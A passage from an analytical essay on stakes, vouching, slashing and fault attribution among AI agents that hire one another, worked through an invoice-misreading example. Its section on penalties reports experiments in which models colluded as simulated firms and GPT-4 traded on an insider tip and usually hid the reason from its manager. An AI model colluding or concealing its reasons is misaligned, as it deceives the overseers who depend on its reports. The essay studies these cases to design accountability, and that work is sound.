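The operator's side is fairly conventional. If the operator planned the fraud, the earlier conditions apply to it directly. If B simply dropped a decimal point, there was no gain to deter, and the penalty has to make care worthwhile instead:

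penalty ≥ cost of extra care ÷ (q × reduction in the failure rate)

Suppose a second reading costs a dollar per invoice and cuts misreadings from 2% to 0.5%. With q at 0.35, the operator will pay for the second reading if the penalty is at least about $190. This works even if the model itself doesn't respond to penalties, but the operator must know its failure rate, which a small operator with few complaints may not.

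Language models respond to penalties less predictably. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Friedman and Resnick's game. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and so the value of a good relationship with the other player. When that chance was 75%, the loss of future cooperation was too small a penalty to deter a self-interested player from defecting. Google's Gemini cooperated in only about 2% of its moves, much as the theory predicts, but OpenAI's model cooperated in about 96%, even though cooperating was no longer in its interest. That is welcome in an agent, but it means that the threat of losing future cooperation wasn't the reason it behaved well.

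*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested sanctions on models acting as competing firms in a simulated market. Each model chose how much to produce, and they often colluded. In one version, a separate program monitored the models for signs of collusion and imposed sanctions. With sanctions, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, over 90 runs per version with six combinations of models. A written prohibition in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. The results suggest that consequences can deter models when instructions alone don't, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because they came with a public rulebook and a way to regain good standing.

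More capable reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents easier to govern through sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game where each decides how much to contribute to a common fund. The models could join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another, or a group without sanctions. Some conventional models sustained high contributions, while reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series did much worse. One possible explanation is that careful calculation leads a model to leave both contributing and punishing to others.

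An older experiment comes closer to testing Becker's condition because it varied the risk of detection. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip less often when the prompt described discovery as likely, but it still sometimes did so. When it did use the tip, it usually hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Penalties give an agent a motive to hide misbehaviour as well as to avoid it, and successful concealment lowers q.

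No real money depended on the model's choice in any of these experiments, and newer models may behave differently. The results also vary too much between models to justify setting the stake on the assumption that B will weigh the odds. Choosing the penalty for its effect on the operator is safer, because the operator can add checks, restrict what the agent may do or switch models. Telling the agent about the stake might help, but the operator would need to test that on the model it uses.

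### Where the slashed money goes

The operator loses the same amount whether the slashed stake goes to the client, to whoever reported the fault or to nobody. Where it goes still affects deterrence, because it changes who looks for misbehaviour and who might report it falsely.

Paying the client compensates them for their loss and gives them a reason to complain. If the payment exceeds the loss, it also gives them a reason to make false claims. PACT therefore repays the client first, up to a limit agreed in the contract, and by default sends any surplus to an account that belongs to neither side. An earlier draft of PACT gave slashed money to neither party in a dispute, so a defrauded client recovered nothing from the stake.

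Paying a reporter attracts people who look for fraud professionally, which can raise q. But the reward competes with the client's compensation. In PACT's worked contract, a successful late challenge leaves nothing for a reward, because the whole stake goes towards repaying the buyer. An outsider who proved the fraud would only recover their own documented costs, from a separate 0.50 USDC fund, so in practice only the buyer has a reason to look for fraud.

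Even a generous reward can fail, because the cheat can pay more for silence. Suppose B stands to lose $2,000 and the reward is $500. B can offer the discoverer $1,000 to say nothing, and both are better off. Raising the reward to the full $2,000 would prevent this but leave nothing for the client. PACT pays the full reward to each person who discovers the fraud independently, so B has to buy the silence of all of them. It also lets the buyer bring challenges. The draft concedes that a seller facing a single discoverer can still buy silence.

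A reward also weakens the penalty if the operator can collect it. B's operator could wait until exposure looked likely, report B from a second account and take the reward. If half of the stake goes to the reporter, the operator loses only the other half. To deter a gain of $100 with q at 0.5, the stake would then have to be $400 instead of $200. The same happens if the payment goes to a client that the operator secretly controls.

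Destroying the money avoids these problems, since nobody profits from a false accusation and the operator can't get any of the stake back. Ethereum mostly destroys slashed coins and pays only a small reward to the validator that publishes the evidence. That reward is enough for conflicting signatures, but finding a misread invoice takes work, and the client would receive none of the stake for doing it.

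Some systems might instead send the penalty to the platform or to whoever judges the dispute. That can pay for investigations, but if judges earn more when they convict, operators will have good reason to distrust the verdicts. Paying judges a fixed fee for each case, whatever the outcome, avoids this problem.

For invoice reading, it seems sensible to use the slashed stake to repay the client up to its proven loss, cover the reasonable costs of whoever found the fault, and destroy the rest. The operator can still recover part of the stake through a false client, so the client should have to show that it made a real payment to an outside party before it receives anything. This is harder to establish when the supplier is in on the fraud.

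## Making the voucher pay for another agent's misbehaviour

S read no invoice and sent no payment, yet under the sample vouch it loses $2,000 when B gets a figure wrong. B's operator could at least have run a better reader. The case for penalising S as well is that its potential loss makes B safer to hire, and that case has three premises:

1. S knows things about B that the client doesn't.
2. S can monitor B or influence how it works.
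3. The threat of a loss makes S use that knowledge and influence.

If all three hold, the client benefits because S chooses B carefully and then monitors it. If S knows B but can't monitor it, the vouch is useful evidence when S gives it but is of little use afterwards. If S neither knows nor monitors B, S is an insurer with very few customers, and its stake only provides compensation.

### Where each premise can fail

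The client can buy some of what S knows by testing B itself. If B charges two dollars an invoice, the client can send it fifty old ones for $100 and learn most of what S learned from its own test. The client can't easily buy knowledge of B's operator, such as whether the operator changes models without notice or has refused to pay earlier claims. S has that knowledge only if its operator deals with B's. S could also use what it knows against the client, by vouching for an agent whose faults it expects nobody to notice before the challenge window closes.

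Monitoring an agent as an outside voucher is harder than it sounds. Microsoft's draft specification for Agent Hypervisor defines three levels of isolation between sessions, only one of which lets an agent read another session's files, and then only after an explicit grant. Without that access, a sponsor outside B's session would see none of B's work there. The client may have good reason to refuse the grant, because invoices show what it buys and from whom. S can still threaten to withdraw its vouch, but that is of little use if S doesn't know when to make the threat.

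Whether the threat of a loss makes S careful depends on how many jobs the stake covers. In the earlier figures, a second reading costs a dollar and cuts misreadings from 2% to 0.5%, and 35% of mistakes lead to a penalty. Suppose S can see the invoices and loses its whole $2,000 stake at the first penalised mistake.

| Invoices covered by the stake | Chance S loses it without checks | With checks | Expected saving | Cost of checks |
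|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.2% | $10.50 | $1 |
| 100 | 50% | 16% | $688 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 83% | $345 | $1,000 |

Checking is worth the money for S when its stake covers one invoice or a hundred. When the stake covers a thousand, S will probably lose it even if it checks, so checking is no longer worthwhile. A large stake spread over many jobs can therefore leave S with little reason to monitor any of them.

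S might also decline to vouch. Even if it reads each invoice a second time, S expects to lose $3.50 per invoice (0.5% × 35% × $2,000), and the check costs another $1. S would need a fee of at least $4.50 to vouch for a job that B does for $2. A stake large enough to matter to the client can price an honest but fallible newcomer out of the market.

Several vouchers don't necessarily watch B more closely than one does. If S already reads every invoice twice, another voucher gains much less from reading them a third time, and each may leave the work to the other. Splitting one penalty between them also gives each less reason to check.

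### What group lending can teach

Economists have studied joint liability most closely in small loans to poor borrowers. Joseph Stiglitz set out the case for it in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (1990). A bank can't see how a villager uses a loan, and a borrower who repays nothing if a project fails is tempted to choose a risky one. Neighbours who both borrow can watch each other, and the bank gives them a reason to by making each pay something if the other defaults.

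Suppose a borrower can put a loan of 100 into a safe project, which has a 90% chance of returning 180, or a risky one, which has a 50% chance of returning 250. The borrower owes 110 after a success and nothing after a failure. The safe project has a higher expected return (162 against 125), but the borrower expects to keep 63 from it and 70 from the risky one. Now suppose that two neighbouring borrowers must each pay an extra 50 when their own project succeeds and the other's fails.

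| Arrangement | Borrower expects from safe project | From risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Individual loan | 63 | 70 |
| Joint liability, neighbours choose the same project together | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Joint liability, each chooses unseen while the other plays safe | 58.5 | 67.5 |

If neighbours can see each other's choices and hold each other to them, they will pick the safe project. If they can't, joint liability makes gambling slightly more attractive. A borrower pays for its neighbour only after succeeding itself, so the rule reduces the reward for success, and the advantage of gambling grows from 7 to 9. Joint liability also moves risk from a bank to people less able to bear it, but Stiglitz showed that the gain from monitoring can outweigh this drawback.

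In *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral* (1995), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate examined what happens when a borrower can't repay. Suppose two borrowers owe 100 each and the bank punishes both unless it receives the full 200. If one has nothing and the punishment would cost the other 250, the other pays both debts, so joint liability prevents a default. If the punishment would cost only 150, the other borrower pays nothing, although it would have repaid its own 100 under an individual loan, so joint liability turns one default into two. Besley and Coate found that strong enough sanctions between neighbours can make repayment worthwhile again.

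A voucher can face the same choice when a platform asks it to replace a slashed stake. If S must post another $2,000 to stay and expects only $1,500 of future profit there, it leaves. The platform loses a sound agent, and everyone S vouched for loses S's backing.

Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan tested joint liability with a bank in the Philippines (*Group versus Individual Liability*, 2014). In one trial they removed it from a randomly chosen half of about 170 existing lending centres. Members of those centres kept meeting every week but no longer had to cover one another's debts. After three years default had not risen, and the converted centres had more members than the others. There were some signs that borrowers with weaker social ties had more trouble repaying after the change.

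The other trial randomly assigned more than a hundred villages where the bank was starting to lend to either group or individual loans. Default rates again did not differ after two years, but the bank created fewer groups under individual liability, apparently because its loan officers were reluctant to lend without other members' guarantees. So joint liability seems to have kept some borrowers out of established centres while making the bank more willing to open new ones.

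These trials show that liability added little to repayment when members could still see at weekly meetings who had failed to pay, and defaulters still risked losing future loans. They don't rule out that peer pressure helps. By contrast, *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2013) found that borrowers became about 6% less likely to miss a monthly payment after an Indian lender switched from individual to group loans. The lender didn't assign the change at random, so this is weaker evidence about liability's effect than the Philippine trials.

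Most of the proposed benefits of group lending depend on social ties that agents lack. Villagers know one another before they borrow, see one another's shops and fields, and have to live together afterwards. S may know B only from fifty test invoices, and B's operator can disappear. A stake can replace some of the social sanction, but it doesn't let S see B's work. The drawbacks of group lending don't depend on social ties, so they carry over to agents. Careful agents may refuse to take on somebody else's risk, and a voucher may leave when its obligations exceed what it expects to earn.

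Borrowers in a group also get something in return for guaranteeing each other, because they all want loans. AgentVouch pays vouchers from sales, but Microsoft's documentation for Agent Hypervisor describes no reward for sponsoring. The most likely sponsors there are agents whose operators already want the newcomer admitted, including other agents run by the newcomer's own operator.

### Agent Hypervisor's slash cascade

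Microsoft's documentation lays out what should happen after a violation. Applied to B, the sequence is:

1. **Violation.** The platform detects that B has violated intent.
2. **Attribution.** It identifies the agent responsible. Version 2.0.0 divided blame among several agents in proportion, whereas the current documentation speaks of one responsible agent.
3. **Full penalty.** B takes the whole penalty for the violation, though the documentation gives no figure for it.
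4. **Slash of each sponsor.** Every agent that sponsored B loses collateral. Microsoft illustrates this with two sponsors, but doesn't explain whether they split one loss or each lose everything they bonded.
5. **Quarantine.** The platform isolates B before any termination.
6. **Demotion.** B drops to the sandbox ring.
7. **Ledger entry.** The platform records the penalties on B and its sponsors in the liability ledger.

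The slashing of sponsors and the quarantine both follow from B's penalty, so the platform could carry them out in either order. The illustrated cascade stops at B's direct sponsors, so it would not reach V if V had sponsored S. But Microsoft's draft specification lists "cascade_slash" among the reasons for quarantine and describes it as a trust cascade from a connected agent's failure, so a platform could quarantine an agent for what another agent did.

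It is unclear how much of this works today. As of May 2026, the reference implementation stored quarantine records but did not enforce them. Each record covers one agent in one session, so even an enforced quarantine might not stop B from reading invoices in another session. An expired quarantine can be a reason to kill the agent, but if nobody has registered the function that shuts B down, the kill switch only records that B is still running.

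None of the draft specification's 23 sections describes vouching with a bonded score or slashing a sponsor. An agent needs a sponsor's attestation for temporary promotion to the ring for irreversible actions, but the specification doesn't require the sponsor to stake anything. The 14 requirements for a conforming implementation cover rings, rate limits, isolation and the audit trail, but not vouching or slashing, so a developer could meet them all without ever penalising a sponsor. The specification names a replaceable liability component with a built-in fallback, but doesn't describe what either must do.

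According to Microsoft's package description, the package's liability module covers sponsorship, penalties, attribution, quarantine and the ledger, and has 39 tests, the same number as in the description of version 2.0.0. This suggests that some code exists, but not that it slashes sponsors on a running platform. One feature in the public preview is only an interface, since an agent can request a temporary promotion but the software always refuses. An operator that wants to rely on the slash cascade should first trigger a violation in a test session and check the sponsor's score.

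The same operator should check the exposure cap, which is off by default and set to 1,000 in Microsoft's sample code. Sponsors bond scores that run from 0 to 1, so if the cap uses the same units, S would need to bond its entire score more than a thousand times before the cap had any effect.

### Liability between contractors in PACT

The IETF draft PACT also makes one agent pay for another's failure, but the agent that pays is the one that hired the other. In the invoice example, A would be the contractor, and B and C its subcontractors. If B misreads the invoice, A receives compensation from B's stake but still owes the client whatever its own contract promised. The facilitator may not reduce A's debt because B failed, or make the client wait until A has recovered its money.

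This has a considerable advantage for the client, who doesn't have to establish whether B or C was at fault. A answers for the result either way, and can argue with its subcontractors separately. Under S's vouch, the client gets nothing from S if C was at fault.

The premises behind joint liability are also more plausible for A than for S. A chose B for this job, wrote B's instructions and saw B's answer before sending any money. A could have checked the $12,000 against the invoice. S may not have known the job existed.

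A contractor can lose more than it recovers from its subcontractors. In one of the draft's examples, the main contract limits the contractor's liability to 180 USDC, and two subcontracts limit each subcontractor's liability to 60. If both subcontractors fail completely, the contractor could owe 180 and recover at most 120. The draft advises contractors to close such gaps but lets them take the risk. The contractor may not recover even the 120, because it can collect only each subcontractor's stake and any payment that the facilitator still holds.

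Two of PACT's rules would also be useful for vouching. An earlier draft let anyone name any contract as the parent of a subcontract, so an attacker could attach a trivial job to a competitor's contract, fail it deliberately and have the competitor's stake slashed. The current draft accepts a subcontract only if its buyer is the seller in the main contract, and counts the buyer's signature as consent. A vouching system needs a similar check that S agreed to back B.

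PACT also stops a contractor from shifting its liability to an agent with almost no money. Without that rule, the contractor could subcontract the whole job to a second account it controls, let that account fail, and offer the client the account's tiny stake as full compensation. A voucher could try the same thing by having a poorly funded agent vouch in its place, so clients should check how much money backs the agent that signed the vouch.

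### One penalty along three vouches

Agent Hypervisor's illustrated cascade ends at the direct sponsors, but a system could carry the penalty further. Suppose S vouches for B, V vouches for S, and W vouches for V. B loses its entire score of 0.45, and each voucher then loses half of what the agent below it lost. With a share r at each link, the voucher k links above B loses

loss = r<sup>k</sup> × B's penalty

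As in Agent Hypervisor, an agent with a score of 0.60 or below goes to the sandbox. The table shows each voucher's score after B's failure, first with no exposure cap and then with a cap of 0.10. The capped result depends on whether the system calculates the next charge from what a voucher lost or from what it would have lost without the cap.

| Agent | Score before | No cap | Cap, next charge based on actual loss | Cap, next charge based on uncapped loss |
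|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| V | 0.69 | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.590 |
| W | 0.65 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.594 |

Without a cap, one misread figure sends all three vouchers to the sandbox. With the cap and charges based on actual losses, all three stay in the standard ring. Under the other calculation, the cap keeps S, which chose B, in the standard ring, while V and W drop out of it although they may never have heard of B. A system that caps losses must therefore also specify that only the capped amount passes up the chain.

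A voucher stops qualifying when its loss is at least as large as its margin above the threshold. At these settings, this happens to S if its margin is 0.225 or less, to V if it is 0.1125 or less, and to W if it is about 0.056 or less. The penalty shrinks at each link, but agents that have only just qualified can still stop qualifying several links away. If each link passes on a fraction r of the penalty, the vouchers in an endless chain would together lose r ÷ (1 − r) times B's penalty. That total equals B's penalty when r is 50%, and is four times B's penalty when r is 80%.

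The penalty can also spread to other agents that S vouches for. Suppose another newcomer, D, has a score of 0.50 and needs S's vouch to reach the standard ring. If S drops to the sandbox and the platform stops counting its vouches, D drops too, and four agents have been removed for B's mistake. Some systems deliberately withdraw access along a chain. BIAN, a banking standards body, advertises "cascade revocation" as a feature of its AGP governance system. This makes sense when D got its permissions from an agent that turned out to be compromised, but little sense when D's sponsor merely misjudged B.

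A cap can reduce a voucher's incentive to monitor the agents it backs. If B's failure uses up S's full 0.10, S has nothing more to lose if the others fail. A cap also leaves clients with more of the risk, which is part of how it protects vouchers from ruin.

The penalty should probably stop at S unless V specifically vouched for S's judgement of other agents. V may have vouched only for S's ability to read invoices, which S did correctly. Reducing S's penalty when it carried out the checks it had promised would also reward care, but would require establishing what S did. Extending the penalty to more vouchers gives an attacker more to gain from framing B, since one false finding could remove several competitors at once.

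### Operators' liability in law

Neither B nor S is a legal person, so a court would look to the companies and people behind them. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a legal framework that focuses on whoever developed, deployed or used an AI system. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's AI Act likewise places its duties mainly on providers and deployers.

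Srinivasan argues that these rules assume one system and an identifiable developer, which isn't the case when agents from several companies hire one another. She objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the companies loses the defence. Its wording seems to cover all of them, so the more serious problem is how to divide the loss when none of them can blame the software.

Existing legal doctrines fit this poorly. Product liability law has rules for a manufacturer that builds someone else's component into its product, but here A chose B while running, without its developer's involvement. An employer is liable for an employee acting under its authority, but the client never authorised B and may not know that A hired it. Courts can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed, and Srinivasan notes that most systems don't record what passes between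 agents.

She suggests three ways legislators could allocate the loss, with quite different results for the client's missing $10,800. Suppose a court holds B's operator 50% responsible, C's 30% and A's 20%, and nobody can find B's operator.

| Rule | What the client can recover |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault | $3,240 from C's operator and $2,160 from A's, leaving $5,400 unpaid |
| Joint and several liability | The full $10,800 from either A's or C's operator, which must then pursue the others |
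| Presumption against the developer of the agent that coordinated the work | Up to $10,800 from A's developer, unless it can show that others were responsible |

The presumption is the closest to PACT, since both start with the party that organised the work. Under both, the client can claim without first reconstructing the whole chain, though A's developer and operator may be different companies.

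None of the three clearly applies to S, which didn't build, run or hire the agent that misread the invoice. S's operator would more likely owe money under the vouch itself, if a court treated it as a guarantee. In England and most American states, a guarantee generally must be written and signed, so the operator could dispute whether its software had authority to sign one. A human guarantor who pays can usually recover the money from the borrower. To do the same, S would need B's operator to be identifiable and solvent, and if S had staked reputation instead of money, it would have no payment to recover.

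## What it means for one agent to be at fault

The sample vouch can be settled without deciding who was at fault. If B reports a wrong amount and the client claims in time, S loses its stake, however careless C and A were. Agent Hypervisor, by contrast, has to identify the responsible agent before it penalises anyone. "Responsible" can mean that an agent caused the loss, broke a rule or a duty, or has to pay.

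The agent that makes a mistake, the agent that fails to do what its operator promised, and the agent that answers to the client can be different agents. Suppose B misreads an invoice and C approves it without opening it. B's operator promised that B would misread at most 2% of invoices, and B has kept to that rate. C's operator promised that C would open every invoice and compare the figures, which C did not do here. A took the job under a PACT contract, which makes it answerable to the client for its subcontractors' work.

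| Question | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose error started the loss? | B | It read $1,200 as $12,000 |
| Who broke a duty? | C | It approved an invoice it hadn't opened |
| Who owes the client money? | A | Its contract covers failures by B and C |

An operator can reasonably owe money without having done wrong. If a platform charges B's operator for every misreading, the operator has a reason to improve B even when B stays within its promised error rate. But the platform shouldn't record these charges as misconduct, because that would lower B's trust score and lead later clients to think B breaks its promises.

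Causation alone rarely singles out one agent. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Under this test, an act causes a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The client would have kept its $10,800 without B's misreading or A's payment. If A pays only approved figures, the same is true of C's approval, so all three agents caused the loss.

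### The decisive error and the earliest inevitable step

Research on failures among AI agents usually looks for one agent and one step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the pattern with Who&When, a collection of 184 failures that three experts labelled by hand. They define the decisive error through an imagined correction:

1. Take a failed run and choose a mistaken step.
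2. Replace that step with a correct one and leave every earlier step as it was.
3. Adjust the later steps so that they are correct too.
4. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass, choose the earliest.

If B had read the amount correctly and reported $1,200, C would have approved that figure and A would have paid it. B is at fault because correcting its misreading would have led to the right payment, and because it acted before A and C.

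Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : Ω(T<sub>≤t</sub> ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T<sub>≤t</sub>) }

Here T<sub>≤t</sub> is the trace up to and including step t, and C(T<sub>≤t</sub>) is the set of feasible ways the run could continue from there. ⊕ appends a continuation to the trace, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure. So t* is the first step after which every continuation fails, and the agent that took this step is at fault. C could still have rejected the figure after B misread it, and A could still have compared it with the invoice after C approved it. If nobody can reverse the payment, failure became inevitable only when A sent it, so A is at fault.

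The definitions give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the other agents. For a decisive error, the assumption is that every agent acts correctly after the corrected step. Taken literally, this definition can count a harmless mistake as decisive. Suppose B had first misspelt the supplier's name in a note that nobody used. If B had spelt the name correctly and every later step had been correct, the run would have succeeded, so the misspelling counts as the earliest decisive error.

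In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead let the run continue from the corrected step. B would presumably still misread the amount, so the misspelling is no longer decisive. *DeFA* (2026) adds a check for whether a correct alternative was feasible at that step, which could clear B if the scan was illegible.

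The step at which failure first becomes inevitable depends on which continuations count as feasible. If A's program pays any approved figure without checking the invoice, no continuation after C's approval can succeed, and C is at fault. If C also approves whatever it receives, failure is inevitable as soon as B misreads the invoice, and B is at fault. An operator could therefore shift fault to earlier agents by building its own agent without any checks.

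Language models also behave partly at random, so the same agent might catch an error on one run and miss it on the next. Suppose B misreads 2% of invoices, C misses 40% of B's wrong figures, and A misses 90% of the wrong figures that C approves.

| Moment | Chance that the client overpays | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Before B reads the invoice | 0.7% | – |
| After B misreads it | 36% | 35 points |
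| After C approves the figure | 90% | 54 points |
| After A pays | 100% | 10 points |

As long as A has any chance of noticing, failure isn't inevitable until A pays. Taken literally, the formula will tend to assign fault to whichever agent takes the last irreversible action. If fault instead went to the agent that most increased the chance of failure, C would be at fault.

Chen and colleagues have another rule that also attributes the failure to C. If an agent is explicitly responsible for catching an error and misses it, they place the failure at the missed check. This is sensible, but it means they use C's duty to decide what C caused. The rule doesn't follow from the formula, because A could still have stopped the payment.

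All these definitions come from debugging. *DCFA* (2026) prefers the decisive error to other targets, such as every error in a trace or the mistake that sets off a cascade, because it is the most useful place to make a repair. Here, the most useful repair might be to make A reject any payment that doesn't match the invoice, but that doesn't show that A's operator deserves a penalty. Even for debugging, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, partly because the severity of a mistake can be subjective.

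### Actual cause

The but-for test fails when two mistakes are made and either alone would have caused the loss. The loss would still have happened if only one of them had been avoided, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it.

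The definition needs a model of the situation, with a variable for each relevant fact (whether B misread, whether C approved) and equations for how the facts depend on one another. In the 2015 version, an event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other facts, if those facts stay as they actually were and X changes, the outcome does not happen.
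3. No smaller part of X meets the other two conditions.

In symbols, the middle condition is

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This means that if X takes a different value x′, while the variables W keep their actual values w, the outcome φ does not occur.

Keeping some facts fixed matters when one event causes an outcome that another would otherwise have caused. Suppose B and a second reader, D, each send A a request to pay $12,000. A acts on B's request, which arrives first, and ignores D's as a duplicate. If B had sent nothing, A would have paid on D's request, so B's request fails the but-for test. But A did not act on D's request. With that fact kept fixed, removing B's request prevents the payment, so B's request is a cause. Removing D's request changes nothing, whichever other facts stay fixed, so D's request isn't a cause.

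The model must include a variable for which request A acted on, or it can't distinguish B from D. Halpern compares this to the evidence a court would use to determine whose bullet killed a victim. A log that recorded only the two requests and the payment would not show which request A acted on.

In the original invoice example, B's misreading, C's approval and A's payment are all actual causes, because every but-for cause is an actual cause. The law sometimes narrows the list through the doctrine of intervening causes. In Halpern's example, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but if he throws the cigarette in maliciously, she is not. By analogy, B would remain a cause if C carelessly overlooked the extra zero. If C saw the zero and approved the figure because its operator was sharing the overpayment with the supplier, the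 fault would be C's, although B's misreading would be the decisive error in both cases.

### Degree of responsibility

An event either is or isn't an actual cause, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure it as

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this agent alone. An agent that didn't cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

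Their main example is an election, which works just as well with checking agents. Suppose eleven agents vote on B's figure and the majority decides. If they approve it 11–0, five agents would have to change their votes, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining approvals became critical. So k is 5, and each agent has a degree of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six that approved has a degree of 1. The five that objected have a degree of 0.

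*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that this measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility. But it would be an awkward basis for penalties. The degrees add up to 11/6 after the unanimous vote and to 6 after the close one, so a platform can't use them directly as shares of a loss. Each agent's degree of responsibility also falls as the number of approvals rises, reaching 1/501 after a vote of 1,001–0. An operator whose agents approve false figures could therefore reduce their responsibility by adding false identities to the vote.

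Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, to take account of what an agent knew:

blame = Σ probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation

An agent's degree of blame depends on the probabilities it assigned before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

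### Dividing the loss with the Shapley value

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to the loss. Economists originally used it to divide a gain among the people who had produced it together, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains. To divide a loss, imagine that the agents fail one at a time. Each pays for the amount that its own failure adds, and its final share is the average over every possible order:

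share of i = Σ<sub>G</sub> [ |G|! × (n − |G| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(G and i) − v(G) ]

Here n is the number of agents, G runs over every group that doesn't include agent i, |G| is its size, and v(G) is the loss if only the agents in G fail. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of G come before i.

Suppose B and C both read the invoice, and both report $12,000. If A pays the lower of the two figures, the client overpays only if both agents misread. Whichever failure is counted first adds nothing to the loss, and the second adds the full $10,800. Each agent's failure is counted second in one of the two possible orders, so each agent pays the average, $5,400. If A pays the higher figure, one misreading is enough to cause the full loss. The failure counted first then adds $10,800 and the second adds nothing, so each agent again pays $5,400.

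| | A pays the lower figure (both errors needed) | A pays the higher figure (either error enough) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Actual cause, earlier versions | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Actual cause, 2015 version | Both are causes | The pair is the cause, and each error is part of it |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley share | $5,400 each | $5,400 each |

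The Shapley value gives the same result in both situations, even though either agent could have prevented the loss under the first rule and neither could have prevented it alone under the second. That is reasonable for splitting a bill between two equally careless agents, but the client can't learn from it that A's rule for choosing between the figures makes the system much less safe.

The shares differ when one agent matters more. Suppose B reads the invoice, and A pays it if at least one of two checkers, C and E, approves B's figure. The client overpays if B misreads the invoice and either checker fails. B's failure completes the loss in four of the six possible orders of the three failures, and each checker's failure does so in one. B therefore pays $7,200 and the checkers pay $1,800 each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a similar three-player structure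 to criticise a measure that bases each player's degree of responsibility on the smallest responsible group they belong to. The measure gives all three players 1/2, although one of them belongs to both groups.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) explains that the Shapley value is attractive because it is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally pay equally, and an agent's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more. Other weights break the first requirement. The Banzhaf index, for example, gives every group equal weight. In the case of B and the two checkers, it would charge B $8,100 and each checker $2,700, a total of $13,500 for a loss of $10,800.

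Better work can still raise an agent's Shapley share of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate shares from the improvement each group of agents could have achieved, given how everyone else behaved. Suppose B can send C either a detailed report or a brief one. C checks reports carelessly, so the detailed report is worth 0 to the client and the brief one is worth 1. If C checked perfectly, they would be worth 10 and 2.

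If B sends the detailed report, it could have added 1 by improving before C and nothing by improving after C, so its share is the average, 0.5. If B sends the brief report, it could have added nothing by improving before C and 8 by improving after C, so its share is 4. The brief report was the better choice for the checker B had, but it raised B's share of the blame eightfold. A penalty based on this calculation would discourage agents from adapting to weak partners.

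Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose that uncertainty about an agent's behaviour should never increase its blame. This protects honest agents from being blamed on a guess. If the rule had no exceptions, however, an operator could reduce its agent's blame by deleting the agent's logs.

#### What the calculation costs

The number of possible groups doubles with each added agent. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, ten form 1,024, and twenty form more than a million. Dividing blame among steps is even harder. In one system that Chen and colleagues studied, runs averaged about 29 model calls, which gives more than 500 million groups of steps.

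An investigator can take the loss as zero when no agent fails and as $10,800 when they all do. For every other group of failing agents, the investigator has to rerun the job with that group left as it was and the other agents corrected. Because the agents behave partly at random, estimating one group's chance of failure to within five percentage points can take about 385 runs. Three agents would need about 2,300 runs, and ten would need more than 390,000. Sampling some of the orders at random takes far fewer runs but gives only approximate shares.

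The reruns also need a safe copy of the job, because rerunning the real one would send another $12,000. When the agents belong to different operators, every operator has to cooperate. If B's operator has changed B's model since the failure, the reruns test a different agent from the one that failed.

Calculating degrees of responsibility does not require averaging over orders, but it does require the same sort of counterfactual information. Chockler and Halpern prove that this calculation is also hard in general, even with a complete causal model. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that combines the two approaches by using the Shapley value to distribute blame within a structural causal model.

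### Where the definitions come under strain

#### Two errors that were each enough

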